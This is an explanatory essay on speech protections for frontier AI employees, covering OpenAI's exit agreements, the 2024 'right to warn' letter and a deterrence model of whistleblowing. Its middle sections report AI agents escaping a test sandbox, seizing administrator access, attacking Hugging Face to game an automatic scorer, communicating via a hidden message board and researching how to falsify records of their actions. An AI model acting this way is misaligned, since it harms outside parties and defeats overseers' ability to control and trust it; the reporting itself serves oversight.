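# The right to warn: speech protections for frontier AI employees and their effect on how companies treat risk

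## What is the "right to warn", and why did AI employees ask for it?

The right to warn is the claim that people who work at AI companies should be free to raise concerns about risk outside the company without losing pay, equity or work, even if the company has broken no law. The phrase comes from an open letter of 4 June 2024, in which thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for this freedom. Both are frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, as do Anthropic, Meta and xAI. The letter appeared less than three weeks after the press revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between their equity and their freedom to criticise it. The dispute continues in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), in which three former employees allege that OpenAI punished them for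 speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers, which the company denies.

### The basic terms

Suppose an engineer at an AI company learns that her managers cut a safety test short to launch a new model on time.

A confidentiality agreement, often called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, is a contract term that forbids disclosure of non-public company information. It bars the engineer from telling a reporter about the test. Trade secrets are a narrower category, limited to non-public information that has commercial value because it is secret, such as the method the company used to train the model. The fact that managers cut the test short is confidential but probably not a trade secret, because a rival could hardly use it to build a better model. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism that reveals nothing secret. It would stop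 the engineer from calling her employer careless even if she drew only on its press releases.

Vested equity means company shares, or share-like units, that an employee has already earned. If the engineer's grant vests evenly over four years and she leaves after two, half of it is hers. Retaliation is punishment for raising a concern, such as dismissal, demotion or loss of equity. The engineer would face retaliation if her manager demoted her for complaining about the test. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger at an employer to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. The engineer becomes a whistleblower when she takes the matter to the board or a regulator.

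### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI is a private company, so its staff cannot sell their equity on a stock exchange. Their equity is held as units, which they can sell only at tender offers that the company occasionally organises. For many employees, these units make up most of their expected pay.

In a letter to an employee who resigned in 2024, OpenAI (2024) said that anyone with vested units, which were pay already earned, had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep them. A release of claims is ordinarily a promise not to sue, but the attached General Release also required the employee to make no disparaging statement calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation, and to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. If the employee broke these promises, OpenAI could recover the equity and its legal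 fees.

The agreement did allow former employees to give information to any state or federal agency. This exception mattered a great deal to someone with evidence of a crime, but it helped much less if the worry was about a legal but dangerous product, since there might be no agency with the power to do anything about it.

The terms were already years old in 2024. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post where former staff said whether they were still bound by such obligations, traces the lifelong ban on criticism to at least 2017.

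Vox, the news site that obtained the documents, also described how OpenAI got most people to sign. In two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review them, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". After another employee refused the first version and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat and said he would keep his units but could not take part in any future tender offer. This threat was subtler, because the company could bar him from ever selling and still say truthfully that it had cancelled nothing. OpenAI's authority to do this came from the company agreement that OpenAI (2023) adopted for Aestas, LLC, one of the entities behind the staff's equity. The agreement let the scheme's manager decide who could sell in a tender offer and, on certain grounds of removal, let the company cut a former member's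 units to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". A California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. In 2023 he told Sam Altman, the chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety". By his account, in a New York Times report syndicated by the NZ Herald, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit papers. He valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million; TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) put it at about $2 million. In a thread started by the user simeon_c on the forum LessWrong, he estimated that the equity would have made up about 85% of his family's assets. He wrote that he wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what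 he would want to say.

Even after he refused, the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining still bound him. He could call OpenAI reckless but could not freely publish the internal facts that readers would need to judge whether he was right.

The public learned of all this on 17 May 2024 from a Vox report, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024). Two senior safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned that week, and former colleagues were conspicuously quiet about why. Piper attributed the silence to the exit agreement, which prohibited even acknowledging that it existed. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. A spokesperson answered "This statement reflects reality" when Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, as her sources believed.

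Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that the provision should never have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". On 22 May Vox published documents that were hard to reconcile with this. Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day condition, and Altman had signed the company agreement of April 2023. Gizmodo read the documents as suggesting that Altman did know. They show only that he signed a long legal agreement containing such powers, not that he had read those pages, though the difference mattered little to an employee deciding whether to speak.

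OpenAI reversed course within the week. It told Vox that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. In a memo of 23 May, seen by CNBC, OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled and would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees. Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity. Sizzltek Wiki's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* reports that he confirmed this in May 2024, but the page is a copy of his Wikipedia entry and so a weak source.

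OpenAI was vaguer about tender offers. A spokesperson said that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change, but did not promise that it wouldn't. The duty of confidentiality stayed the same.

The evidence for what OpenAI demanded is unusually good because it consists of the contracts themselves. None of the reports identified anyone whose units the company had cancelled. But even if a threat is never carried out, it can keep workers silent because they fear being punished. Lawyers call this a chilling effect.

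### The letter of 4 June 2024

Twelve days after the memo, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the complaint to the whole industry. Eleven of its thirteen signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names: all four signatories then working at OpenAI and two who had left. According to Kokotajlo, the current OpenAI staff feared retaliation. The only current employee of any company to sign openly was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had earlier worked at Anthropic. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the text.

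Thirteen volunteers, nearly all from one company, are no sample of the industry. The letter is good evidence of how some people at OpenAI felt in the spring of 2024 and carries no first-hand testimony about Meta or xAI. Its argument, though, is a general one and does not depend on the number of signatures. In outline it runs:

1. AI companies hold substantial non-public information about the abilities and limits of their systems, the adequacy of their protective measures and the level of risk.
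2. They have only weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society, and one cannot rely on all of them to volunteer it.
3. They have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and specially designed forms of corporate governance are not enough to change that.
4. Without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, yet broad confidentiality agreements let them voice concerns only to the companies themselves.
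5. Ordinary whistleblower protections do not fill the gap, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks are not yet subject to regulation.

Recent events at OpenAI lay behind the third premise. In November 2023, the nonprofit board with power over OpenAI's business dismissed Altman, but he returned within days and most of the board resigned. This gave OpenAI employees a reason to doubt their company's governance structure, though one failed dismissal does not show that every such structure will fail.

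The fourth premise concerns confidentiality duties, which OpenAI's concession in May left unchanged. These duties can be broad. The General Release defined "proprietary information" to include trade secrets and computer programs, but also staffing, practices, contract provisions and "philosophies". Under that definition, an account of how little time a company gives its safety staff could count as proprietary.

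The invented engineer's case illustrates the fifth premise. If no law required the safety test, her managers broke no law by cutting it short, so a statute that protects people who report lawbreaking may not protect her. Lawrence Lessig, the legal scholar who advised the group for free, made the same point to the New York Times. The premise was stronger in 2024 than it is now because, as The Information notes, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act have since introduced whistleblower protections aimed at AI companies.

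OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held called rigorous debate crucial and pointed to existing channels for staff, including an anonymous integrity hotline.

### The four principles

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. William Saunders, a signatory and former OpenAI research engineer, published a commentary, *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, on what each would mean in practice. He stresses that these are principles, not draft laws, and that anyone putting them into force would have to work out the details. All four depend on the idea of a "risk-related concern", which means a reasoned claim that an AI system, or the way a company builds or tests it, is causing or could cause serious harm.

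Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits. The principle covers only opinions and public information, not company secrets. In practice, a company would remove any ban on criticism from its exit papers, release people who had already signed one, and promise that critics could sell their units on the same terms as everyone else. OpenAI had done most of this by the time the letter appeared, but it had not made the promise about selling units, and Saunders complained that the company had still not clarified the matter.

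The second principle calls for a "verifiably anonymous" process through which staff can take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Here confidential information does change hands, but only among recipients with a reason to receive it. Saunders wants the report to reach all of them at once, so that someone without a conflict of interest sees it even if the company would prefer to bury it. His example of a bad system is a telephone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling. An internal hotline would therefore not be enough, however anonymous. (OpenAI's later *Raising Concerns Policy*, of January 2026, lists AI safety concerns among the things staff may report.)

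The third principle is a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise risk-related concerns with the public as well as with boards and regulators, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property. A company would have to narrow its confidentiality agreements, or at least stop enforcing them in full. Saunders imagines a company whose managers say among themselves that they do not care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee who repeated this outside the company would breach a typical confidentiality agreement, even though competitors could not use the information. He also accepts that an employee would be abusing this freedom if she used it to attack her manager over something unrelated to the company's AI systems.

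The fourth principle goes furthest. It would bar retaliation against employees who publicly share risk-related confidential information "after other processes have failed". This is not a general licence to leak, though critics can easily mistake it for one. The signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing such information unnecessarily, and that they should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists with all three recipients named in the second principle. They claimed the freedom to go straight to the public only while no such process exists. A company could therefore remove most of the reason for public disclosure by creating one.

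In Saunders's example of a legitimate disclosure, an employee reports a concern, hears nothing within the 30 days that company policy promises for a response, and then speaks to a reporter while keeping the confidential details to a minimum. He considers it illegitimate for her to ignore a working channel and post a rant that includes intellectual property. These examples leave two difficulties unresolved. By Saunders's reading, the fourth principle covers all confidential information related to a concern, which on his definitions includes trade secrets, but the third principle excludes them. The letter also makes the fourth principle depend on whether an "adequate" process exists. It lists the recipients such a process must have, but doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. A company will tend to think its own channel is adequate, while an employee whose warning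 has gone nowhere will tend to disagree.

Whether companies should accept these principles depends on two factual claims that the letter asserts but does not demonstrate. The first is that employees can inform the public, because they know things about risk that outsiders cannot find out and can explain them in a form others can judge. The second is that companies change what they do when employees speak out. In TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’*, Juliette Powell, a New York University professor who has studied employee protests, says that open letters from employees alone "don't amount to much without the support of the public". The two claims need separate tests because a company may ignore an accurate warning or change course over a mistaken one.

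## What can employees tell the public that outsiders cannot find out?

The signatories' case begins with an information asymmetry, meaning that staff at a frontier AI company know things the public does not. Staff use models before anyone else, read the test results and sit in the meetings where managers decide whether to launch. The public gets the finished product and whatever the company chooses to publish about it. But the argument also needs the premise that only staff could supply the missing information. If an outside tester, a regulator or a reporter could also get it, an employee's warning adds less, even if the information is still secret.

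The signatories gave no example of what they knew. This baffled Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist who directs Northwestern University's Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence. He wrote in *The Open Letter* that he had expected an account of dangers such as bias, misinformation and loss of control, and instead found a complaint about non-disclosure agreements. He accepted that whistleblowers need protection, but thought that people who believed the danger was real should speak up and accept the consequences, since they were clever enough to find other work or write books.

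*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* names all the dangers on Hammond's list except bias, which it covers only loosely under "existing inequalities". It offers no inside evidence, but demanding that first means asking the signatories to break the confidentiality agreements they are complaining about. Hammond also wrote as if all of them had left, although four still worked at OpenAI and could have lost their jobs. He is still partly right, because OpenAI had already released most former staff from the ban on criticism, and at least one signatory, Saunders, had something concrete to say when he described a specific security failure to the US Senate three months later.

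### Four kinds of inside knowledge

Staff may know what unreleased models can do, how models performed in safety tests, whether the company follows its own rules, and how managers make decisions under pressure. Outsiders are much more likely to find out some of these things than others.

Unreleased capabilities are hard to see from outside. The public usually learns what a new model can do, and how it was tested for safety, from the system card that the company publishes with it. A model that never goes on sale may never get one. Governments can also miss unreleased models. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) describes a US framework under which companies submit models for government review 30 days before their debut, but the administration has not made the criteria or the list of participating companies public. This kind of rule would probably miss a research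 prototype, which has no debut. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises the same doubt about Europe's reporting rules. When a company uses a model only internally, its staff may be the only possible source of information about it until something goes wrong.

Outsiders can learn more about the results of safety tests, partly because companies sometimes publish unflattering ones. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model had escaped an isolated system after a researcher challenged it to, and had then taken further steps that nobody had asked for, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. METR, an outside research organisation that tests AI models, has documented 44 incidents in which agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with little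 supervision) from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. But outside evaluators see only what the company lets them see. Employees can tell the public which tests the company skipped or shortened, and which results it left out.

Companies often publish their own rules, but outsiders cannot see whether they follow them. Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, cites the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are voluntary promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability. She proposed that the government license independent auditors, to whom companies could show confidential material without publishing it. Regulators with legal powers could also check in principle,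 but in practice they may get little. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. This is one party's account of a dispute, but it shows why even a regulator with subpoenas would find it useful to have an employee tell it which documents to ask for.

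That leaves decisions made under pressure, such as when the managers in the earlier example chose to cut a safety test short. A system card would at most record the tests the company ran, and an outside evaluator would have no reason to be present when the managers made that choice. Journalists do report on such decisions, but they mostly learn of them from staff, so their reporting is hardly a substitute for what employees know.

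### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a test environment cut off from the internet. Two models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale. The other, a more persistent research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used, did most of the damage.

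OpenAI described the sequence in a technical report published on 26 August 2026. The dates matter mainly because they show who knew about the agents' actions.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training had found a way to the open internet | Around this time an internal team saw forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board |
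| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Agents overloaded an internal software service, which failed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control and closed the gaps they knew of; leaders of incident response did not know of the message board |
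| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected |
| 19–20 July | Agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems set off a new alert | Staff investigated, contacted Hugging Face and found the link |

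OpenAI told the public on 21 July. According to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, while OpenAI stresses its own alert of 19 July. Both accounts are partly right. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. That reply confirmed the suspicion OpenAI's alert had raised. Either way, Hugging Face had announced the breach four days before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

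OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. Outside researchers think there were more signals than it listed. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that on 13 May the agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the site's servers, apparently to test its defences (Reuters, in the Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*). He and others who reviewed the evidence stressed that they saw no sign of a breach that day. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event. It had disclosed that an agent used someone else's credential to look for a file, but the researchers said the probing went further.

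This counts against the strongest version of the front-row argument. Wiedermann-Moeller had no inside access, yet he apparently found something that OpenAI's own investigation had missed or left out. An AI system that acts on other people's computers leaves traces there that outsiders can read, but only afterwards. He found these traces months too late to prevent anything.

OpenAI also invited three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. They spent six days on its premises and read about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board, that they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. It also found that the agents attacked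 mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept their answers as honestly earned. They already had a way to generate the answers, although the press had commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test, as Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

No employee would have needed to leak any of this, and an employee working alone probably could not have pieced it together. But the inquiry had limits. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators read almost nothing from before 7 July. The May incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators said that, except where they noted it, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment,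 but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they called often unreliable, and they admitted that they made some judgement calls partly to avoid deterring companies from inviting investigators in future. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that official air-crash investigators have.

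The published accounts explain the agents' behavior much better than the employees' decisions. A critical commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, criticizes OpenAI's report for including essentially no employee reasoning. The report does not explain why the on-call staff let the June run continue, or why what one team saw in May had not reached the leaders of incident response by July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Until it publishes more, only its staff can answer these questions.

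The incident also shows that staff can warn only of what they notice, however well the law protects them. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known that the agents were inside Hugging Face while they were there, so no employee could have reported it then. Before that, several groups each had part of the evidence. The team that saw the forbidden internet access in May could have raised an alarm more than six weeks before the break-in, but only if it had recognised the danger. The on-call staff who looked at fuller evidence a month later decided that the test could go on. In a large company, the people who see a warning sign may never meet the people who could understand it.

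Still, staff can notice dangerous conditions before anything happens. Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said no extra security followed. The New York Times saw the messages, and DT Next carried its report under the title *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper the company takes any security concern seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

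The two employees saw that if a model misbehaved, the company might not find out. That is roughly what happened, although they did not foresee an attack on Hugging Face. Their warning is the episode's best evidence that an inside view helps employees spot risks, because it was early, correct and about something outsiders could not observe. But reporters went looking for warnings after the attack, and nobody has counted the emails from worried staff about problems that never occurred. A full record might make employees look less prescient.

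### What insiders told the Senate in 2024

On 17 September 2024 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "Insiders' Perspectives" on AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses: Saunders; Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until the upheaval of November 2023; Margaret Mitchell, a former research scientist at Google AI; and David Evan Harris, a policy adviser at the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by someone who attended, reports that the witnesses insisted it was not too late to act, which is a political judgement that requires no inside knowledge.

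Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, said that for long periods OpenAI's systems had weaknesses that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, get past the access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. This disclosure is useful because it is specific, someone with the company's records could check it, and an outsider could hardly have guessed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents that got into OpenAI's internal systems in July 2026 were able to read 956 stored secrets. That incident involved different weaknesses nearly two years later, so it supports his broader complaint that OpenAI did not make internal security a priority more than it supports his specific claim.

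Saunders also told the senators that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was supposed to work out how to control much more capable systems, no longer existed. Anyone could check that, but his explanation that its leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get resources is harder to check because it concerns their motives. He also said that a new OpenAI model, o1, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Saunders had left the company months before it announced o1, so he was probably explaining a published result rather than revealing a hidden one. Such explanations are also useful to the public, but they require expertise more than a right to warn.

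Toner's most important factual claim was that "some companies" let the launch date determine how much safety work gets done, when a clear safety standard should determine the launch date. She named no company or launch, so nobody could have tested the claim as stated. The emails that the New York Times later saw give an example from OpenAI. One example does not establish an industry-wide habit, but of the claims made that day, this one has perhaps held up best. Her remark that OpenAI taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line" is her interpretation of events she lived through, and others who were there may interpret them differently.

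Toner also said that many people inside the companies thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defined as AI roughly as smart as a human, was achievable within 10 or 20 years. Some, she said, thought it could take as little as one to three years. Her account was useful to senators who thought talk of AGI was marketing, but it is not evidence that these opinions were right.

The forecasts are harder to score. Saunders called it plausible that a company could build AGI in as little as three years. That period ends in September 2027, but he claimed only that it was plausible, so he would not necessarily be wrong if no company had built AGI by then. His warning about AI systems that carry out cyberattacks on their own and hide their misbehaviour is easier to test. Both have now happened on a small scale. The agents attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so, and METR's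 investigators found that the agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, with minor successes in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. These incidents fall far short of the catastrophe Saunders feared, but in 2024 a sceptic could have called such behaviour speculative.

He was less accurate about how OpenAI would fail. He expected the company to miss a dangerous capability because it tested too hastily. In 2026, OpenAI was measuring the relevant capability but did not notice the model using it.

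### How much weight to give an insider's opinion

Insiders disagree with one another, as Toner acknowledged when she told the senators that experts "disagree wildly" about what to expect and that no neutral method exists to settle it. This is a serious objection to relying on their forecasts, but a much weaker one to relying on their reports of fact. For example, two engineers can hold opposite views about whether AI will end in disaster and still agree that nobody was monitoring a particular test.

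The facts can also be wrong, especially at second hand. Within days of OpenAI's admission in July 2026, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that three OpenAI models had taken part in the hack, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. OpenAI's technical report names two. The source may have been counting a different internal model that got into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, but this is a guess, and readers in July had no way to tell. The same article's claim that the agents needed only hours was correct. OpenAI found that they went from their first foothold to administrator-level access in under 13 hours.

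People who speak are also a self-selected group. Saunders told the Senate that he and other employees who had resigned doubted that OpenAI would be ready in time, but people who resign over safety can be expected to have such doubts. Colleagues who think the company is careful have little reason to write open letters. Silence doesn't show that employees are content either, since some feared for their equity or their jobs. The number of employees who speak is therefore very weak evidence of what the rest think, and an anonymous survey of the whole staff would be far better.

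Most of these employees have also seen only one company, or two at most. Saunders generalized from what he saw at OpenAI when he claimed that the whole industry has the same incentive to rush. He may be right, but the better evidence for a wider problem came later, from other sources. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have each said that their models hacked real systems during testing, and METR's 44 incidents span several developers. Kokotajlo told the New York Times after the attack that this was "in some sense" a problem specific to OpenAI, though he added that the other companies were not much better. Because he worked at OpenAI, he has more authority on that company than on the others.

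Employees' estimates of the probability of catastrophe deserve the most caution. In September 2026 Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI, posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The Standard quotes the post in an AFP report on the dismissal of three researchers, and the Wall Street Journal named Balesni as one of them. His post was a judgement that readers could not check, because it disclosed nothing about any model, test or decision. Executives and eminent scientists also make such estimates publicly. Toner's testimony quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, putting the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%.

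It is somewhat interesting that people who build these systems hold such views and keep building them. But a number like Balesni's can rest on private evidence or on public arguments, and the number alone does not show which. If it rests on private evidence, the public needs that evidence. Saunders's report about the access controls would have been just as useful from an engineer who thought the risk of extinction was zero.

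## How could freer speech make a company more careful?

An employee who knows of a danger makes her company safer only if her knowledge changes what its managers do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which cites the right-to-warn letter, quotes the view that whistleblowers can help by "surfacing misconduct, identifying systemic risks, and fostering accountability". But misconduct has already happened by the time it surfaces, so the stronger hope is that speech protections will deter it, because managers who expect shortcuts to be exposed will take fewer of them, even if nobody ever speaks up.

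### A small model of deterrence

Suppose a company gains an amount G by skipping a precaution, perhaps because it can launch a month earlier. A number n of its staff know about this. Each of them tells someone outside the company with probability q, and if anyone does, the company loses L in fines, lost customers and other costs. If the employees decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − q)^n, so the chance that at least one speaks is:

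P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

A company that skips the precaution gains G and expects to lose P × L, so the precaution is worth taking when P × L is greater than G. Formal models of corporate crime contain much the same rule. In De Mot and Mungan's model (*Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, 2024), a firm with one employee breaks the law only if its benefit from the crime is at least the punishment multiplied by the probability that the employee reports the crime.

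The numbers in this table are invented. G is $30 million throughout.

| Invented case | n | q | L | P | P × L | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff are afraid to speak | 20 | 1% | $100 million | 18% | $18 million | Skips the precaution |
| Staff are a little freer | 20 | 3% | $100 million | 46% | $46 million | Takes the precaution |
| Fewer people know | 5 | 3% | $100 million | 14% | $14 million | Skips the precaution |
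| Exposure costs less because no law was broken | 20 | 3% | $50 million | 46% | $23 million | Skips the precaution |

A small increase in each employee's willingness to speak can change a company's decision. If q rises from 1% to 3%, the company decides differently, even though each employee is still 97% likely to say nothing. When twenty people know and exposure would cost $100 million, the decision changes at a q of about 1.8%. That threshold rises to about 4.5% if exposure would cost only $50 million, and to nearly 7% if it would cost $100 million but only five people know.

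The same arithmetic shows when freer speech achieves nothing. If q rises from 0.1% to 1%, the company in the example still skips the precaution, and if q rises from 3% to 10%, the company was already taking it. The decision also depends on the values the managers believe, so a manager who is sure that nobody will talk isn't deterred, even if she is wrong. The model covers only deliberate choices, so it doesn't apply to a danger that nobody has noticed, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

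In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted the people whom developers publicly credited for their models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Most of them would know nothing about one shortened test, so n for a particular decision is probably far smaller. It may also shrink as AI takes over engineering work. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could train the AI systems that do this work to report violations themselves. People could remove that training, but they would know they had done so.

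On the other hand, a warning can be taken seriously even if the employee did not witness the problem. *Not just hearsay and rumor*, by Stubben, Burris and colleagues, analysed more than two million reports that staff made through the internal systems of publicly traded US companies, and found that managers were more likely to believe and act on second-hand reports than first-hand ones. The same may not be true of journalists or regulators.

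### When employees do not decide independently

The formula for P multiplies together each employee's chance of staying silent, which is correct only if employees decide independently. This is doubtful inside a company, where staff share managers, contracts and lawyers. In the extreme case where all twenty always make the same choice, P falls from 46% to 3%.

Even partial correlation can lower P a lot. Suppose that nine times out of ten the staff are too frightened to speak at all, and that the tenth time each speaks with probability 30%. The average q is still 3%, but P is only about 10%, so the company skips the precaution. Anything that moves everyone's q up and down together lowers P for a given average q, because extra speakers add little when one is enough.

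Fear is the obvious shared influence. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a theoretical paper about Britain's National Health Service, assumes that staff judge their managers by how those managers treated earlier whistleblowers. Each punishment that staff see makes them more confident that management is committed to rejecting reports, and so less willing to report or to support someone who does. One conspicuous dismissal can therefore lower q for everyone who hears of it. Colleagues may also help build a documented case against the whistleblower, which gives managers plausible deniability. This lowers L instead, because a discredited report does the company less damage.

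Money is one reason employees stay quiet about risks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research on how people act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward, and points out that a launch or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. When employees are paid mostly in equity, nearly everyone who could speak up has the same financial reason not to.

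Employees may also wait for one another to speak, if each wants the danger exposed but would prefer that a colleague suffer the consequences of exposing it. Economists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In its simplest version, each person becomes less likely to act as the group grows, and the chance that anyone acts falls slightly. If each employee considers the personal harm from speaking to be 80% as large as the value of exposure, the chance that at least one speaks is 24% in a group of five and 21% in a group of twenty. In this case, contrary to the table, a company would gain nothing by hiding the danger from fifteen of the twenty.

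Dependence can also help, because others may find it easier to speak once one person has. This doesn't change P, which covers only whether anyone speaks, but a second witness makes the first harder to dismiss and so raises L.

### What exposure costs, and when it costs little

L stands for several different costs, and they fail for different reasons.

Regulators and courts can impose the most direct ones. Shy (2025), in *Whistleblowers and Product Safety*, analyses a manufacturer whose workers alone can see that it has cut costs in a way that makes defects more likely. The manufacturer avoids the cheaper process because a worker might report it, provided that the regulator would react by making it produce the goods again. The incentive is stronger if the manufacturer must also compensate buyers who suffer damage. But if a warning concerns something lawful, the regulator may be unable to fine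 the company or order it to act, and L is then limited to the losses that the public and the market can impose. q can also be lower in such cases, since California's general whistleblower statute, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains, does not protect someone who discloses a serious risk to public safety that breaks no existing law.

Promoting whistleblowing can also weaken oversight. *Auditing with a Chance of Whistleblowing*, by Nan, Tang and Ye, shows in a model of auditing that when policy promotes whistleblowing, the enforcer investigates less if no one has made an allegation. Auditors then have less reason to be thorough, and under certain conditions detection gets worse overall. An AI regulator that took a lack of allegations as a sign of safety would likewise investigate too little at the companies where staff were most afraid to speak up.

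A damaged reputation can hurt a company even without any law. IZA World of Labor, in an overview of internal whistleblowing, lists falls in the share price and possible shareholder lawsuits among the costs of public disclosures. For a private company like OpenAI, the nearest equivalent to the share price is the price investors will pay in its next funding round. Pressure from customers is less dependable, because they have good reason to leave if a product endangers them but much less if it endangers strangers. For example, a business that uses a model to write software loses nothing directly if the developer failed to test whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen. Exposure also does little harm to a company when customers suspect every rival of the same thing or cannot tell a serious warning from a grievance.

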